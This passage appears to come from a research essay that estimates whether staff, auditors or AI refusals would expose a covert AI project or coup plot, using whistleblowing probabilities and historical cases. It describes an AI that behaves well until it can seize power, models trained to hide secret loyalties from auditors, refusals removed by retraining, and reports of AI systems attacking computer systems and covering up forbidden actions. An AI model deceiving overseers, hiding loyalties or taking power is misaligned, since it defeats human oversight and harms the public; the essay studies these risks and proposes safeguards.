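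The leaders could cut off a doubter's access to the newest models without dismissing him. Automation makes it easier to sideline people this way. Robert Bacher could use a signed resignation to keep Los Alamos out of military hands because the laboratory needed him. A project has much less to lose from a threatened resignation if its AI systems can do the work of a physicist or an engineer. Forethought describes a more extreme case, in which weapons research needs no human workers and so has none who might expose it.

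If leaders replaced doubters with AI, the doubters' share of the staff could fall without anyone resigning. If leaders instead replaced people to save money, without singling out doubters, the number of doubters would fall but their share would stay about the same. The number matters more than the share if one person's report is enough to reveal a fault.

### How likely everyone is to stay silent

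Suppose that every member of a team knows about a grave fault and that each would independently report it with the same probability, *p*. The chance that none of the *n* members does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each member reports the fault | Nobody reports it in a team of 30 | In a team of 10 | In a team of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 60% | 86% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 11% | 51% |

Nobody knows which row is more realistic. A commenter on *Snowdenizing UFAI* pointed out that about five million Americans held security clearances and guessed that conscience had motivated only ten or twenty leaks in two decades. That suggests a tiny probability per person, but most of those people never saw anything they would have wanted to expose, and telling a manager about a fault takes much less courage than telling a newspaper.

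The same arithmetic can compare the effects of a biased staff and a small one. Suppose that 40% of AI researchers are outspoken and have a 20% chance of reporting a grave fault, while everyone else has a 5% chance. A randomly chosen researcher then has an 11% chance of reporting it, and the probability that nobody in a team of 30 does so is about 3%. Now suppose that outspoken people are only 0.4 times as likely as the others to join, be chosen and stay. This is a slightly stronger filter than the one that filled Argentina's Battalion 601 with weak graduates. Outspoken people then make up only 21% of the staff, the average chance of reporting falls to about 8%, and the probability that nobody reports the fault rises from 3% to 8%.

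If the project instead picked people at random but employed only ten, the probability of silence would rise from 3% to 31%. Adding the filter would raise it to 43%. In this example, team size matters much more than make-up, which supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on numbers. The filter would have to be far stronger to matter as much. A leader who personally chose each member for loyalty might create a filter that strong, but ordinary self-selection probably would not.

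These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful. Members who joined because they underestimated the same danger will tend to dismiss the same warning signs. They see the same reports and rely on the same monitoring software, so an error in either misleads them all. Each may also take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, or stay quiet after seeing what happened to the last person who complained. If managers have divided up the work, most members may not know about the fault.

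A shared atmosphere can matter even more. Suppose half of such teams have leaders who welcome bad news, and each member has a 10% chance of reporting the fault, while fear keeps everyone silent in the other half. The average chance is still 5%, but the probability that nobody in a team of 30 reports the fault is 52%, compared with 21% if every member had a 5% chance. Making people in the open teams four times as likely to report hardly helps. It raises the average chance to 20%, but the probability of silence is still 50% because nobody in the other teams reports anything. One complaint may also encourage several others, but only if someone is willing to make the first one.

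The people who receive a report can also decline to act on it. The LessWrong commenters disagreed about what the Manhattan Project's military leaders would have done if the physicists had found a real chance of igniting the atmosphere. One thought the army would have accepted the scientists' judgment, since it could not check the calculations itself. Another expected the army to go ahead if the chance was just under 1% and to remove anyone who kept protesting. In a covert AI project, the recipients would usually be the people with the most to lose from stopping.

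### Whether plotters would take care for their own sake

Plotters need an AI that obeys them. One that pursued its own goals could ruin the plot or turn on them, so even an unscrupulous leader has a selfish reason to look for misalignment. This reply has some merit, and it means a covert project would be careless only up to a point. An obviously disobedient system would be useless to the plotters, and Forethought agrees that they would be less likely to use one.

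The danger is an AI system that behaves well only until it no longer has to. Forethought considers it possible that people would attempt a coup with such a system without knowing what it was. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The plotters would have a motive to check for this but may not be able to detect it, and their plans could make detection harder. If they train a model to hide its loyalty to them from auditors, they also teach it the skill it would need to hide something from them.

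Plotters also have less time. Suppose that their AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, that another month of testing and repair would reduce this to 17%, and that each month brings a 5% chance of exposure. If they act now, they succeed with a probability of 80%. If they wait, they succeed only if nobody exposes them and the AI is aligned:

0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79

The plotters in this example do slightly better by acting now. Members of a lawful project, with no fear of exposure, would take the extra month. The plotters therefore impose a greater risk on everyone else, even though they are neither reckless nor mistaken about the odds.

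The plotters' self-interest also does not guard against every danger. A LessWrong commenter feared that the people in any AI project would check more carefully that switching it on would go well for them than that it would go well for outsiders. Roodeplaat's scientists followed strict safety rules while making poisons to kill other people. Plotters would have strong reason to make sure an AI followed their orders, but much less reason to make sure those orders could not hurt people in a distant city.

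### Whether a cover story would attract careful people

A covert project might look like lawful research to nearly everyone who worked on it. Its recruits would then be much like those of any other AI laboratory. They might be especially careful people if the cover story was that the project would make AI safe or protect the country from cyberattacks.

A project can recruit people without telling them its real purpose, which is the most convincing reply to the claim about self-selection. Project Coast did this through front companies, and Bletchley Park recruited people who did not know what the work was. A good cover also lets a project employ more people, because it hides the faults they might report. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of reporting an obvious fault, the probability that nobody reports it is 60% in a team of ten but only 0.6% in a team of 100.

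A cover cannot help with faults that only the inner circle can recognize. An engineer who believes he is testing a system for the army may notice that it lies to users or breaks out of its test environment, but he will not see anything wrong when it takes orders from one official if he thinks the official is entitled to give them. The inner circle is still small and still picked for loyalty. The cover is also fragile, because careful people are the most likely to question it. Once they learn the truth, they may object more strongly than people who accepted it from the start.

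Some plots would not need a separate staff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the AI to refuse unethical instructions, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. The AI can later help the company's leaders build loyalty to themselves into the next generation of systems. Everyone involved at the start works at an ordinary company for ordinary reasons, so self-selection into contested work explains little about such a case until the leaders choose whom to tell.

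### Whether the AI's refusals would matter more

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to IT之家, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 examples of its work into categories, and Claude models judged how automated each was. They found no part of the work that Claude did entirely by itself.

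If this continues, whether AI models comply could matter more than whether staff do. Forethought recommends that developers train models used for AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. A covert project would then have to overcome those refusals as well as any objections from its staff.

Those refusals have two weaknesses. First, a misaligned model might help with a coup for reasons of its own. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Second, if a model refuses, all its copies probably refuse, but anyone who can retrain it can remove the refusal from every copy at once. A leader who wanted to corrupt a thousand human researchers would have to persuade or replace them one by one, and any of them could tell outsiders.

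For now, people still have to do the retraining, so the staff's scruples matter again at this step. A project that has automated most of its other work may have very few engineers who can change what a model will refuse, perhaps three or four. In the table above, there is an 86% chance that nobody in a team of three reports a fault if each member has a 5% chance of doing so. Automation therefore makes the character of most of the staff less important and that of the last few people with control over the models much more important, until the project needs no people at all.

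### Reporting, auditing and refusing

Most proposed remedies would increase the number of people who can raise an alarm or make it safer to do so. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts and designed safeguards for a project run by the US government. Her proposals include a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not merely record them. A representative would speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous. The law would protect anyone who disclosed information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts with powers from Congress could block the training of a new model.

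Anonymity could help a lot in a team where fear keeps people silent. A power to pause the project would help with stopping work, which depends most on courage. However, Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures for a government project open enough to have a board, and plotters would not adopt them. The safeguards would have to exist already in the companies and agencies where a covert project might start, and reports would have to reach someone outside the leaders' control. A channel that ended in the president's office would be useless if the president was part of the plan.

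Outside auditors have a further advantage because they were not recruited by the project's leaders or attracted by its cause. Forethought wants auditors to examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They will verify safety practices and report incidents.

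Kokotajlo suggests opening the process much further, with companies giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. The companies would also publish their reasons for thinking each model safe and let employees criticize those reasons in public without approval. If each of the 10,000 researchers had a 0.05% chance of finding and reporting a serious fault, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one did so would be over 99%. The true figure would be lower, because outsiders who use the same methods will miss some of the same faults. But they are less likely than a hand-picked team to share the company's blind spots.

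Openness also gives information to rivals. Kokotajlo used to oppose it because he expected it to cause a race, but he now thinks the race is happening anyway. He adds that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, so secrecy may hide a project mainly from the people meant to oversee it. He is not confident in his proposals, and as with any audit, auditors could examine only the models they know about. But a hidden training run would need a lot of computing power, so auditors who could account for all of a company's computers might notice that some were missing from the records, even if nobody inside had reported anything.

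Public refusal by researchers depends more than the other remedies on how many people take part. If nearly everyone a project needs refuses, it fails or has to settle for less capable people, but if only the most worried refuse, they may leave the work to colleagues who worry less. A promise by companies avoids this problem because it does not identify which employees would speak up. Kokotajlo wants chief executives to declare publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A commenter on *Snowdenizing UFAI* suggested that people who could never build an AI themselves promise money to anyone who suffers for exposing a dangerous project, which also gives recruiters no list of names to avoid.
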